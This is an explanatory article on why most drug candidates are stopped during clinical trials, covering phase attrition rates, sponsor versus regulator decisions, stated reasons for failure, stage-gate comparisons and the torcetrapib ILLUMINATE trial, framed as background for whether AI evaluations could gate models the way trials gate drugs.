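# Why most drug candidates are stopped in clinical trials, and which features of drug testing AI evaluations could have

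## The phases of drug testing and how many candidates survive them

A clinical trial is an experiment in which doctors give people a treatment and record what happens to them. Before a company may sell a new drug in the United States, the European Union or most other places, it must test the drug in a series of these trials and send the results to a government regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. The company or institution that develops the drug, pays for the trials and applies for approval is called the sponsor. Analysts usually count programmes, each of which is one drug for one disease, so a drug in trials for both asthma and eczema counts as two. Fewer than one in ten programmes that enter human trials end in approval.

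Developers of AI models also test their products before release, using evaluations, which are tasks and experiments that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Whether evaluations could stop models the way trials stop drugs depends on why drugs are stopped. The reason could be the outside regulator. It could also be that trials count deaths and heart attacks, which are hard to dispute, or that the sponsor cannot rework the data once they are in. Most candidates may also never have worked, and companies may drop many of them for business reasons. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how drug testing works and at which stages candidates are dropped.

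### What each phase tests, and who decides

The sponsor first tests a candidate in cells and animals, then asks the regulator for permission to test it in people. In the United States, the trial may begin 30 days after the request unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

In Phase I the sponsor gives the drug to a few dozen people, traditionally healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they tolerate and how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The first group takes a very small dose, and each later group takes a larger one if nobody in the previous group fell seriously ill. Cancer drugs are often too toxic for healthy people, so the first volunteers in those trials are patients. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline, describes a wider shift, with sponsors now often enrolling patients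 in Phase I and looking for early signs that the drug works as well as for harm.

Phase II is the first proper test of whether the drug helps against the disease. The sponsor gives it to patients, commonly a hundred or a few hundred, and often compares several doses. Phase III tests this again on a larger scale, with hundreds or thousands of patients over months or years. It usually includes the pivotal trials, which are meant to supply the main evidence for approval. Regulatory review follows and involves no new patients. The regulator's staff examine the sponsor's data and decide whether the data meet the legal standard for safety and effectiveness.

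After each of the three phases, the sponsor decides whether to continue. Managers in many industries call a scheduled review like this a stage gate. At each gate, a committee continues, changes or stops the project, and the kill rate is the share of projects reaching the gate that the committee stops. No outsider has to approve the sponsor's judgement that a drug is worth another hundred million dollars. However, the regulator can halt a trial it considers dangerous, and many large trials have a data monitoring committee, independent of the sponsor, that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. The regulator makes the main decision only at the last gate.

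### The parts of a trial

Suppose a sponsor has a pill meant to prevent heart attacks. Giving it to a thousand people and counting their heart attacks would show very little, since nobody knows how many they would have had without it. So the investigators divide the patients into two groups at random. Randomisation ensures that the groups differ only by chance in age, diet, severity of illness and anything nobody thought to measure. One group takes the pill and the other takes a placebo, which is an inert copy of it, or an existing treatment if a good one exists and withholding it would be wrong. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Blinding matters most when the outcome involves judgement, because a patient who knows she has the real drug may report less pain, and a doctor who knows it may see an improvement that isn't there.

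An endpoint is an outcome that the investigators measure. Before the trial starts, the sponsor names one endpoint (occasionally more) as primary, and the trial succeeds or fails on that. This prevents the sponsor from choosing whichever outcome looks best after the results are in. A result usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a sponsor tested a useless drug on twenty unrelated outcomes, it could expect about one of them to look like a success.

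Endpoints also differ in how closely they match what patients care about. A hard endpoint, such as death or a heart attack, matters in itself and leaves little room for judgement. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as the cholesterol level in a blood test, that stands in for the outcome of interest. Sponsors use surrogates because trials with hard endpoints are slow and expensive. If 2 in every 100 patients have a heart attack each year and the pill prevents a quarter of these, a one-year trial with 500 patients in each group would record on average 10 heart attacks on placebo and 7.5 on the pill. Luck alone easily produces a gap that small, so the sponsor would need many thousands of patients, several years, or both. Doctors can measure cholesterol in every patient after a few weeks, and a few hundred patients are enough. But that trial would show only that the pill lowers cholesterol,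 not whether it prevents heart attacks.

### A thousand programmes

Citeline keeps a commercial database called Biomedtracker, which follows drug programmes from phase to phase. From 10,954 programmes with activity between 2014 and 2023, Chancellor calculated that 47.3% of those in Phase I moved on to Phase II, 28.0% of those in Phase II moved on to Phase III, and 55.0% of those in Phase III led to an application for approval. Of the applications, 91.8% succeeded. Each of these moves is a phase transition, and multiplying the four rates gives the likelihood of approval, the share of programmes entering Phase I that eventually reach the market:

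0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7%.

The percentages are easier to grasp as a crowd of 1,000 programmes that start Phase I together.

| Step | Who decides | Programmes entering | Pass rate | Stopped here | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Sponsor | 1,000 | 47.3% | 527 | 473 |
| Phase II | Sponsor | 473 | 28.0% | 341 | 132 |
| Phase III | Sponsor | 132 | 55.0% | 59 | 73 |
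| Regulatory review | Regulator | 73 | 91.8% | 6 | 67 |

So 933 programmes end without approval. The regulator turns down only about 6 of them, well under 1%, and sponsors stop the rest. The regulator's share of the losses was also small from 2003 to 2011, when it approved a lower proportion of applications, 83%. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the phase rates from an earlier analysis of that period. At those rates, roughly 900 of every 1,000 programmes would fail, and the regulator would turn down about 21 of them.

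The figure of 6 in 933 is not a reliable measure of the regulator's influence, though, because a sponsor whose Phase III trial has failed can guess how the FDA would judge it and has little reason to pay for an application. Chancellor attributes the high pass rate at review to the quality of the applications, which implies that sponsors have already weeded out the weak ones. The attrition figures cannot show how much of this weeding sponsors would do if there were no regulator.

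Phase II stops the largest share of the programmes that enter it, 72%, but Phase I stops more programmes in total because it comes first and tests all 1,000. Only 473 programmes reach Phase II, fewer than the 527 that Phase I stops. Phase III stops far fewer, but Chancellor calls failures there the most expensive, because by then the sponsor has paid for the largest trials.

A "pass" in these figures means only that the programme continued to the next phase. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* uses typical rules. A drug passed Phase I if it had a Phase II trial, and passed Phase II if it had a Phase III trial. It was a medical failure if it missed its primary endpoint or had serious safety problems, and a commercial failure if nobody had done further work on it for two years. Both kinds of failure lower the success rate equally, so a 72% failure rate in Phase II doesn't mean that 72% of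 the drugs didn't work. A drug can also pass a phase on weak results if its sponsor is hopeful enough.

### Why other counts give other answers

People in the industry commonly quote a success rate of 10%. That number comes from the 2003–2011 analysis, which put the likelihood of approval at 10.4%. Later reports from the same database put it at 9.6%, then 7.9% for 2011–2020, and then 6.7%, which is Chancellor's figure. The 7.9% comes from a 2021 report by Citeline's database business and BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, and is based on 9,704 programmes at 1,779 companies.

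The last two figures share a source and a method, so we can trace the drop between them to particular phases. The Phase I pass rate fell from 52.0% to 47.3%, Phase II from 28.9% to 28.0%, and Phase III from 57.8% to 55.0%, while the pass rate for regulatory review rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.8%. More than half of the decline therefore happened in Phase I, and none in regulatory review. The two periods overlap by seven years, so the change between the years they don't share must have been much larger. Chancellor's three-year figures support this, with the Phase I pass rate falling from above 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023.

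Chancellor sees this largely as good management, because sponsors look for efficacy sooner and drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. That is plausible, but the candidates that pass Phase I have also done worse in Phases II and III, and they should have done better if Phase I were now removing those that used to fail later. Chancellor finds the Phase III decline worrying and suggests that companies may have pursued the easier targets first or may now be taking on harder diseases.

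The chance of a drug getting from Phase I to launch fell from 16.4% for 1996–1999 to 7.5% for 2008–2011, then recovered to 11.6% for 2012–2014, according to Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller in *Trends in clinical success rates*.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found a rate of 14.3% for 18 large pharmaceutical companies between 2006 and 2022, the figure furthest from Citeline's 6.7%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what was counted.

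The first difference is that Citeline counts programmes, while Schuhmacher and colleagues counted active ingredients and asked whether each won a first approval for anything. If ten molecules are each in trials for two diseases, and two of them succeed in one disease each, the success rate is 2 in 20 (10%) by programmes but 2 in 10 (20%) by molecules. The molecule count also leaves out approvals after the first. Schuhmacher and colleagues think this may be why AbbVie came last of the 18, at 8.1%, since its anti-inflammatory drug Humira won approval for eight adult and four paediatric or juvenile uses, and made nearly $200 billion.

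Schuhmacher and colleagues selected 18 of the top 20 companies, keeping those that had existed throughout the period and had shown consistently successful research. This is a reasonable way to get comparable companies, but they are unlikely to be typical of the industry. Large companies also buy many of the drugs they sell. About 65% of their newly approved drugs in 2015–2021 came from outside, mostly from small biotechnology firms. A large company can wait to see which of the small firms' drugs look promising, and the ones it doesn't buy never enter its record. Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest that their 14.3% could serve as a benchmark for the whole industry, but that seems too high given how they chose the companies.

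The 14.3% also depends slightly on the averaging method. It is the mean of 18 company rates, so Novo Nordisk, with 6 approvals from 29 ingredients, counts as much as Pfizer, with 27 from 234. Pooling all the companies gives 274 approvals from 2,092 ingredients, or 13.1%.

Finally, the two groups calculated differently. Citeline works out a success rate for each phase and multiplies the rates together. IQVIA, another large data company, gives the standard definition of a phase rate as the number of programmes that progressed divided by the number that either progressed or were terminated by the sponsor, leaving out those still under way. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025. Many of the drugs that reached the FDA in 2014–2023 had therefore entered Phase I before 2014, and most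 of those that entered Phase I late in the period have yet to reach the FDA. The 6.7% is the chance of success for a hypothetical programme that goes through every phase at that decade's rates, much as life expectancy is calculated by applying a single year's death rates to a newborn's whole life.

Schuhmacher and colleagues object that this method handles some modern trials badly, since sponsors increasingly merge two phases into one or skip a phase. They instead divide the number of first approvals in the period by the number of ingredients in trials. This avoids the problem with merged and skipped phases, but trials that overlap either end of the period distort the rate. Including drugs that were already in Phase III in 2006 raises it, because most of the risk was behind them, while including drugs that started Phase I in 2021 lowers it, because they could hardly have won approval by 2022.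 Schuhmacher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not correct for this overlap.

Which figure to use depends on the question. Programmes are the better unit for measuring how often testing leads a company to stop, because abandoning a drug for one disease is a real decision even if the molecule is still being developed for another. Something nearer the higher figure is better for estimating how many molecules ever become medicines, at least for large firms, though even then roughly six in seven molecules fail.

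### Differences between diseases, and the latest figures

The likelihood of approval also varies about fourfold between disease areas. In Chancellor's data it ranges from 19.1% in haematology (diseases of the blood) to 4.5% in respiratory disease. It is 17.0% in dermatology, 6.0% in cardiovascular disease, 5.3% in neurology and 4.7% in oncology. A plain average of the 15 areas would be about 9%, but the overall rate is only 6.7% because so many programmes are in areas with low approval rates, above all cancer. A shift of investment towards cancer therefore lowers the industry's success rate even if the drugs in each area get no worse.

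The newest evidence, for 2025, comes from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of IQVIA, which also runs trials for sponsors. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that success rates across the industry were unchanged from 2024, but gives no figure. Roland (2025), in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, found that Phase III success rose in 2024. IQVIA's president of clinical development wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that productivity improved in 2025 because of stronger late-stage performance, but the public summary of the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the improvement in productivity "was not sustained". The Institute's measure of productivity combines success rates with the length and complexity of trials, so the two statements may rest on different components. Neither suggests a large change in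 how many candidates survive.

In Roland's 2026 article, small drug companies' programmes that had used AI, mostly to design the molecule, passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, well ahead of comparable programmes without it. They did no better than the others in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to judge. The group is small, but if the pattern holds, AI has so far helped drugs pass Phase I, where safety matters most, but not Phase II, where most of them turn out not to work well enough.

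Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell the underlying data. Citeline sells access to Biomedtracker, and Chancellor's paper also introduces its tool for estimating a drug's chances. The IQVIA Institute sells its full report under licence. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases, with a risk of bias in what gets included. Schuhmacher and colleagues used ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's public register of trials. But sponsors fill in that register themselves, nobody outside verifies the entries, and companies tend to disclose as little as they can about Phase I to avoid helping competitors.

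## What stops candidates, and how industrial project reviews compare

Pass rates do not show why sponsors stop drugs, and two recent reviews of the reasons seem to contradict each other. Biology accounts for about three quarters of failures in one review, while business reasons are the most common cause in the other.

### Failed drugs and terminated trials

In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected 36 sets of figures from 17 publications on why drugs failed in clinical trials between 1963 and 2016. (NAMs, or "new approach methodologies", are laboratory and computer methods that might replace animal tests.) They counted weak efficacy, safety problems and poor absorption or clearance as biological reasons. They counted everything else as non-biological, including cases where the company gave no reason. Biological reasons were the majority in all 36 sets and accounted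 for 76.9% of failures on average, compared with 23.5% for non-biological reasons. The total slightly exceeds 100%, probably because some drugs failed for several reasons.

The average is rough because it gives equal weight to sets ranging from 8 to 503 drugs. Several of the researchers also have an interest in the result. Some work for groups that campaign against animal experiments, and others for companies that sell alternatives, such as Emulate, which makes chips containing human cells. Companies use animal tests to screen out unsafe and ineffective drugs before human trials, so attributing a large share of failures to biology supports the argument that those tests work badly.

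Heather Bowling and three co-authors published the other review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery in December 2025. They examined 3,180 Phase II and Phase III trials that sponsors terminated between 2013 and 2023. According to Epistemic AI (2026), the company where Bowling is a vice-president, sponsors most often stopped trials for strategic or business reasons, such as mergers and changes of priority, ahead of weak efficacy. The share of late-stage trials that ended early rose from 11% to 22% over the decade. Business reasons accounted for most of the rise, while safety and operational problems stayed about level. Epistemic AI sells the software that the researchers used, and its announcement of the results also advertises that software. But the reasons rank in the same order in a separate database. AdisInsight's *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024* lists 226 trials that stopped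 between January and July 2024 because of the sponsor's strategy, and 65 because the drug had not proved effective or safe.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the groups counting different things. If a trial runs to its planned end and the drug misses its primary endpoint, the drug has failed, but nobody has terminated the trial. Filipova's figures include that drug, but Bowling's don't. Bowling's figures include a trial that a company cancelled after a merger, even if the drug is still being tested in another trial.

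A rough calculation shows that this difference is large enough for both findings to be true. Suppose 100 programmes are in Phase II, with one trial each. At the pass rate in Citeline's data, about 72 will go no further. If sponsors terminate 22 of the 100 trials early, at least 50 of the 72 failed programmes must have completed their trials. Suppose also that half of the 22 terminations were for business reasons, and that sponsors dropped another 6 programmes for business reasons after their trials had finished. Business reasons would then account for 11 of the 22 terminations but only 17 of the 72 failures, or 24%, which is almost the same as Filipova's figure. This is only an illustration, because the business figures are invented and real programmes often have several trials.

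A much larger study, *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It covered 28,561 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had stopped early. The researchers trained a language model on several thousand explanations for stopping that people had sorted by hand, then used it to sort the rest. The most common reason was that too few patients had enrolled (36.7%). Efficacy and safety together accounted for only 12.7%, although the paper cites an estimate that they explain 79% of clinical failures.

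The two percentages are compatible because only 7.9% of the trials in the register stopped early. Out of 1,000 trials, about 79 stopped early, and about 10 of those stopped over efficacy or safety. If lack of efficacy is the main reason drugs fail, nearly all the evidence for it must come from trials that ran to the end.

The reasons for stopping also change during a trial, partly because a trial reveals little about the drug until patients enrol. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* compares trials in mainland China that stopped before anyone had enrolled with those that stopped afterwards. Before enrolment, commercial or strategic decisions accounted for 40.4% of the stops and the drug itself for 15.7%. After enrolment, the figures were 19.1% and 46.3%.

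Differences in what was counted cannot explain the doubling in Bowling's study, though, because it counted the same things over time. Filipova's data stop in 2016, and only 5 of the 36 sets are from the 2010s. Business reasons may well have become more important since then.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

In a letter, a reader named Groenen objected that Filipova's review confused where a drug fails with why it fails. A drug may miss a biological endpoint because the company chose the wrong target in the body, the wrong patients or the wrong dose. In their reply, *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) said they had only collected the reasons reported in the original studies and had not tried to find the root cause of each failure. They added that nothing Groenen cited showed that bad decisions were the main cause.

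Groenen's distinction matters a great deal for animal testing, but less for the question of what stops drugs. If a company tests a drug at too low a dose and sees no benefit, the trial has still stopped the drug, even though a better test might have shown that it could help people.

Groenen also raised the authors' possible bias. They replied that they had registered their protocol in advance, that two reviewers had extracted the data independently, and that Groenen had identified no actual error. The 77% is close to other estimates. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite 79%, and a 2016 study of late-stage failures by Hwang and colleagues, which also came up in the exchange, attributed 57% to efficacy, 17% to safety and 22% to commercial reasons. The authors' interest seems more likely to have affected their conclusions about animals than the count.

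Another objection is that the failure rate may be what Groenen calls an "economic equilibrium". Companies try to abandon weak drugs quickly, regulators raise their standards, and the remaining diseases get harder to treat, so failure stays common even as the science improves. Filipova and colleagues accept that these pressures may affect when companies stop and which drugs they choose, but argue that these pressures do not explain why the reported reasons are mostly biological. Both sides could be right, because a company that became better at choosing drugs might use that skill to attempt harder diseases, and its drugs would still fail mostly for biological reasons.

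Some historical evidence supports this. According to figures from Kola and Landis that both sides discuss, problems with how the body absorbs and clears drugs caused about 40% of clinical failures in 1991 but fewer than 10% by 2000. The overall failure rate did not fall, averaging 88.1% in the 1990s and 90.7% in the 2000s in Filipova's data. Groenen thinks the drugs that used to fail because of absorption now fail for other reasons. The reply points out that Kola and Landis offered this only as a possibility, but it is what one would expect if many candidates had more than one fatal flaw.

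Companies also don't always fully explain why they stopped a trial. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the explanation is an optional text field limited to 160 characters, according to *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*. Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, reports that sponsors gave no specific reason for 24.1% of the trials terminated between 2010 and 2021. A company that has lost confidence in a drug can also truthfully write that its priorities have changed, without explaining why.

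Razuvayevskaya and colleagues looked beyond the stated reasons for stopping trials by checking whether genetic evidence supported the drugs being tested. Most drugs act on a particular protein, and sometimes independent genetic evidence suggests that the protein matters in the disease. For instance, people with an unusual version of its gene may be more likely to get the disease. Drugs with genetic support do better in trials. The odds that a stopped trial had this support were 0.73 times those for other trials. For trials stopped because the drug seemed not to work, the ratio was 0.61.

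Trials that stopped for lack of patients or for business reasons also had less genetic support than usual, but trials that stopped because of COVID-19 did not. The pandemic interrupted trials of good and bad drugs alike, so the business stops should look like the COVID-19 stops if they were also unrelated to the quality of the drug. The researchers conclude that some sponsors had probably lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave. Differences between diseases could produce part of this pattern, since 48% of the stopped trials were in cancer. The result for drugs that seemed not to work held both within cancer and outside it.

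These researchers also have an interest in the result, because they work at Open Targets, which was founded to get drug developers to use genetic evidence. *Why clinical trials stop*, an announcement from EMBL, the European laboratory that employs several of the researchers, says such evidence "halves the odds of early stoppage". But the paper's own ratio of 0.73 is a reduction of about a quarter.

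### How many projects industrial reviews stop

Managers and consultants often complain that stage gates in other industries stop almost no projects. McKinsey's *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’* asserts that funding is "rarely delayed or halted" at a traditional gate, but McKinsey advises companies on how to run such reviews. Few measurements exist of the share of projects stopped, and they depend heavily on the stage from which projects are counted.

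The closest match to the drug figures comes from an old study, *Project NewProd* (Cooper, 1980), which covered almost 200 new industrial products. Robert Cooper later developed Stage-Gate, the best-known version of the gate system. Of the products that companies developed, 21.9% were killed before launch, 18.7% failed commercially and 59.4% succeeded. If the kills had been spread evenly over three gates, each gate would have stopped about 8% of the projects that reached it, compared with 53%, 72% and 45% in the three phases of drug testing.

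Cooper also reports that out of every 58 product ideas, 2 reach the market and 1 succeeds, so companies drop 97% of ideas before launch. This is higher than the share of drug programmes that end between Phase I and approval, but companies presumably dropped most of the ideas at a first screening, before spending much money on them.

Surveys by the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), an American professional body, give a figure in between. Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues report in *Best practices in new product development and innovation* that companies needed 11.0 ideas for one success in 1990, 6.6 in 1995 and 7.0 in 2004. In those years, 58% or 59% of launched products succeeded, so one success took about 1.7 launches. Companies must therefore have dropped between 74% and 84% of ideas before launch. The association's 2021 survey, of 651 companies, has no figure for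 ideas per success.

Albert Link and Mike Wright studied 1,878 projects at small American firms, funded by grants from a federal research programme. About a third failed, meaning the firms did not complete them, according to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes regional innovation. The funders included the National Institutes of Health, so some of these projects were probably medical.

| What was counted | Share stopped before the end |
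|---|---|
| Product ideas, Cooper | 97% |
| Product ideas, PDMA surveys of 1990–2004 | 74–84% |
| Products in development, Cooper | 22% |
| Grant-funded projects at small firms, Link and Wright | about 33% |
| Drug programmes from Phase I to approval, Citeline | 93% |

Other sources do not provide a usable kill rate. *New product success factors* (Cooper and Kleinschmidt, 1990) states that most new product projects are killed. Only 47 of the 250 projects in its sample were killed, but Cooper and Kleinschmidt chose the sample to compare killed projects with successes and failures, so it does not show how common each outcome is. Statistics Finland's *Prevalence of ongoing and abandoned innovation activities by size category of personnel* (2010) found that 9.6% of Finnish firms had abandoned or suspended a project between 2006 and 2008. This is a share of firms, so a company that dropped one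 project out of fifty counts the same as one that dropped all fifty. The benchmarking organisation APQC has the relevant figure, the share of development projects that companies launch, from 1,363 companies, but reserves the results for members (*Percentage of product/service development projects launched as commercial products/services annually*).

The evidence on how companies run their gates is better. Cooper and Edgett surveyed 211 businesses for *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (2012) and found that in about half of them, gate meetings served as project updates and did not produce decisions. Among the businesses with the best results from new products, 85% had written criteria for stopping or continuing a project, compared with a quarter of those with the worst results. Cooper and Edgett run the companies that own and sell Stage-Gate, so they had reason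 to find that disciplined gates improve results. They also recruited respondents partly from their own mailing list. Businesses on that list are likely to take gates more seriously than most, which makes it more striking that gate meetings produced no decisions in about half of those surveyed.

The 22% figure for products in development gives some support to the claim that industrial reviews stop few projects, but it is a single figure from 1980. It also leaves out much of the testing of new products, because customers judge an industrial product after launch. *New Products*, a later handbook chapter by Cooper, reports that about 40% of launched products fail. A drug company has to find out much more about a product than an industrial company does before it can sell it.

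### The same test with different candidates

Even complete and accurate data on the share of projects each review stopped would not show which reviews were stricter, because that share also depends on how many of the projects were good enough to pass.

Suppose that a drug either works or does not, and that p is the share of candidates that work. Two numbers describe the test. Its power is the chance that it passes a candidate that works, and its false positive rate is the chance that it passes one that does not. The candidates that pass are the working ones that the test recognises plus the useless ones that get through by mistake:

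pass rate = p × power + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

Rearranging this gives the share of candidates that work:

p = (pass rate − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate).

In Citeline's data, 28% of programmes pass Phase II. If the power is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.1, which are reasonable round numbers for a trial of this kind, then p = (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 26%. Roughly three quarters of the candidates entering Phase II would not work. Now give the same test to a portfolio in which 90% of the candidates work:

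| Out of 1,000 candidates | 26% work | 90% work |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and pass | 206 | 720 |
| Do not work, but pass | 74 | 10 |
| Pass in total | 280 | 730 |
| Kill rate | 72% | 27% |

The test is equally strict in both columns, but one kill rate is nearly three times the other. A kill rate can also be high when the test isn't strict at all. A committee that chose 28% of its projects by lot and stopped the rest would have the same kill rate as Phase II, but would learn nothing about which projects were good.

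This may help to explain two results from the PDMA surveys that seem to conflict. In 2021, the most successful firms said they were more willing than others to stop projects. According to PDMA's *The Best vs. the Rest*, the best firms in 2012 needed 4.5 ideas for each success, compared with an average of 7.0 in 2004. Firms that start with better ideas can be quick to stop the bad ones and still stop relatively few.

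The 26% estimate of p depends on the assumed power and false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 0.2, p falls to 13%. If companies often choose the wrong dose or the wrong patients, as Groenen suggests, power is lower than 0.8, and a power of 0.6 would raise p to 36%. The Phase III pass rate provides a partial check. In the first column of the table, 206 of the 280 candidates that pass, or 74%, really work. If Phase III also has a power of 0.8, and a false positive rate of 0.05, about 60% of the 280 should pass it. The actual figure is 55%, so the fit is approximate, and it would be worse if Phase III had a power of 0.9, which would raise the prediction to 67%.

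The false positive rate is a better measure of strictness, and Cooper's 1980 figures allow a rough estimate of it for industrial gates. Of 100 products, 21.9 were killed and 18.7 passed every gate but failed in the market. If all the killed products would also have failed, which is the assumption most generous to the gates, there were 40.6 bad products and the gates let through 46% of them. The rate is higher if some of the killed products would have succeeded. Some probably would have, since Cooper and Kleinschmidt found that killed projects and failures did not generally have the same characteristics. Managers had given weight to the competition in a market, for example, though it did not distinguish successes from failures. A commercial failure is not the same as a drug that does not work, but letting through at least 46% of bad products is much laxer than the 10% assumed for Phase II.

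The formula treats every stop as a failed test, but some stops are business decisions. If Filipova's 23.5% applies to Phase II stops, sponsors would stop about 17 of every 100 candidates for non-biological reasons, and 28 of the remaining 83, or 34%, would pass. If the business stops fell equally on good and bad drugs, p, the share of candidates that work, would rise from 26% to 34%. If they fell only on drugs that did not work, p would be 28%. The genetic evidence suggests something in between. Even if half of all Phase II stops were business decisions unrelated to the drug, p would be 48%, so slightly more than half of the candidates still would not work.

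## Two heart drugs that improved blood tests but not outcomes

The number of useless drugs that pass a trial depends partly on what it measures. Pfizer developed torcetrapib, and Novo Nordisk is developing ziltivekimab, to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Both drugs changed patients' blood in the way their sponsors intended, so both would have passed a trial that measured only that. But in the sponsors' large trials, which counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths, more patients died on torcetrapib than without it, and ziltivekimab made no difference.

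### The theory behind torcetrapib

Cholesterol travels through the blood in small particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries it into artery walls, where it can build up into plaques that cause heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) removes it from artery walls, and people with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease. By the early 2000s, doctors were using drugs called statins to lower LDL and prevent heart attacks, but heart disease was still the leading cause of death in the United States, so raising HDL seemed like the natural next step.

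A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so a drug that blocks CETP should raise HDL and lower LDL. Good evidence suggested that this would help patients. The review *Unravelling HDL* describes studies in which people with gene variants that made CETP less active had less heart disease, and one such variant was linked to exceptionally long life among Ashkenazi Jews. Another review, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, reports that blocking CETP prevented plaques in rabbits. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that the CETP blocker torcetrapib raised HDL by up to 90% and lowered LDL by up to 42% in healthy volunteers. The one bad sign in the early trials was a small rise in blood pressure.

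Pfizer badly needed torcetrapib to work because its statin Lipitor, which brought in $13 billion a year, would lose patent protection in 2010. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) put the company's investment in torcetrapib at nearly $1 billion. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that the drug could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades. Pfizer hoped for FDA approval in 2007 but abandoned the drug two days after Kindler spoke.

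### The ILLUMINATE trial

The ILLUMINATE trial ended the development of torcetrapib. Between August 2004 and December 2005, investigators enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them first took atorvastatin (Lipitor) for several weeks, while doctors raised the dose as needed to bring their LDL below 100 milligrams per decilitre. The investigators then randomly assigned half to take torcetrapib as well, in a double-blind design. Because everyone was on a statin, the trial tested whether torcetrapib added anything to the best existing treatment.

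Barter, Caulfield and colleagues reported the main results in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2007). The primary endpoint was the time until a patient's first major cardiovascular event, meaning death from coronary heart disease, a non-fatal heart attack, a stroke, or a hospital stay for unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack). Hospital stays for unstable angina are a less objective measure than the other events because they depend on a doctor's decision to admit the patient. The investigators planned to follow patients for about four and a half years.

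The blood tests went as Pfizer had hoped. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group was 72.1% higher than at the start and LDL cholesterol was 24.9% lower. But the group's systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, had risen by 5.4 millimetres of mercury.

### What the data monitoring committee saw

Only the trial's data monitoring committee, not Pfizer, could see whether patients on torcetrapib were dying more often than the others. Such a committee, often called a data safety monitoring board in American trials, is small. It typically includes several doctors who specialise in the disease, at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. The sponsor appoints and pays the members, but they should not work for the sponsor, treat patients in the trial or have a financial stake in the result. A separate statistician prepares reports for them that show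 the results by treatment group.

The sponsor sees at most the combined totals for both groups. By the start of December 2006, 133 of the 15,000 people in ILLUMINATE had died. That total would not have looked alarming for people with heart disease or diabetes, but the committee could see that 82 of those who died had been taking torcetrapib and 51 had not.

There are several reasons to keep the sponsor blind. Managers who knew their drug was slightly behind might change the trial to help it, and doctors who heard it was ahead might stop enrolling patients who could end up on placebo. The figures can also be worth a great deal of money. Anyone at Pfizer with access to the monthly death counts could have predicted that its shares would fall when it announced the result. They fell 11%, and the company lost $21 billion in market value, according to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on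 Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

In ILLUMINATE, the committee reviewed deaths every month and outcomes such as strokes and heart attacks every quarter, according to the FDA's account in DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006). Frequent checks make false positives more likely. If a drug has no effect and a committee checks the results at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. Before the trial starts, committees therefore agree on stopping boundaries, which are thresholds the evidence must cross before they will consider stopping. The boundaries are strictest early on, when there are few events and chance has the most influence. One common rule for stopping because a drug works requires a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. Committees can also recommend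 stopping because a drug is unlikely ever to show a benefit, as with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

The gap in deaths in ILLUMINATE would not have met the one-in-a-thousand rule. The two groups were almost equal in size, so if torcetrapib had no effect on survival, each of the 133 deaths was about equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 82 to 51 would then occur slightly less than 1% of the time, and repeated checking raises the chance of seeing such a split. But committees usually require less evidence of harm than of benefit, because more patients could die while they wait for certainty. Heart failure and other problems were also more common on torcetrapib, and Berenson reports that the committee had concluded the figures could not shift in the drug's favour.

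A month earlier, the committee had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Philip Barter, who chaired the trial's steering committee, said in Pfizer's announcement (2006) that the investigators had believed the study was going as expected.

The decision to stop the trial was formally Pfizer's. Its chief scientist heard the news at 7 a.m. on Saturday 2 December. Senior executives were discussing it by 8 a.m. and had agreed to stop the trial less than three hours later. Pfizer told the FDA at 4 p.m. and announced the end of the whole programme that evening.

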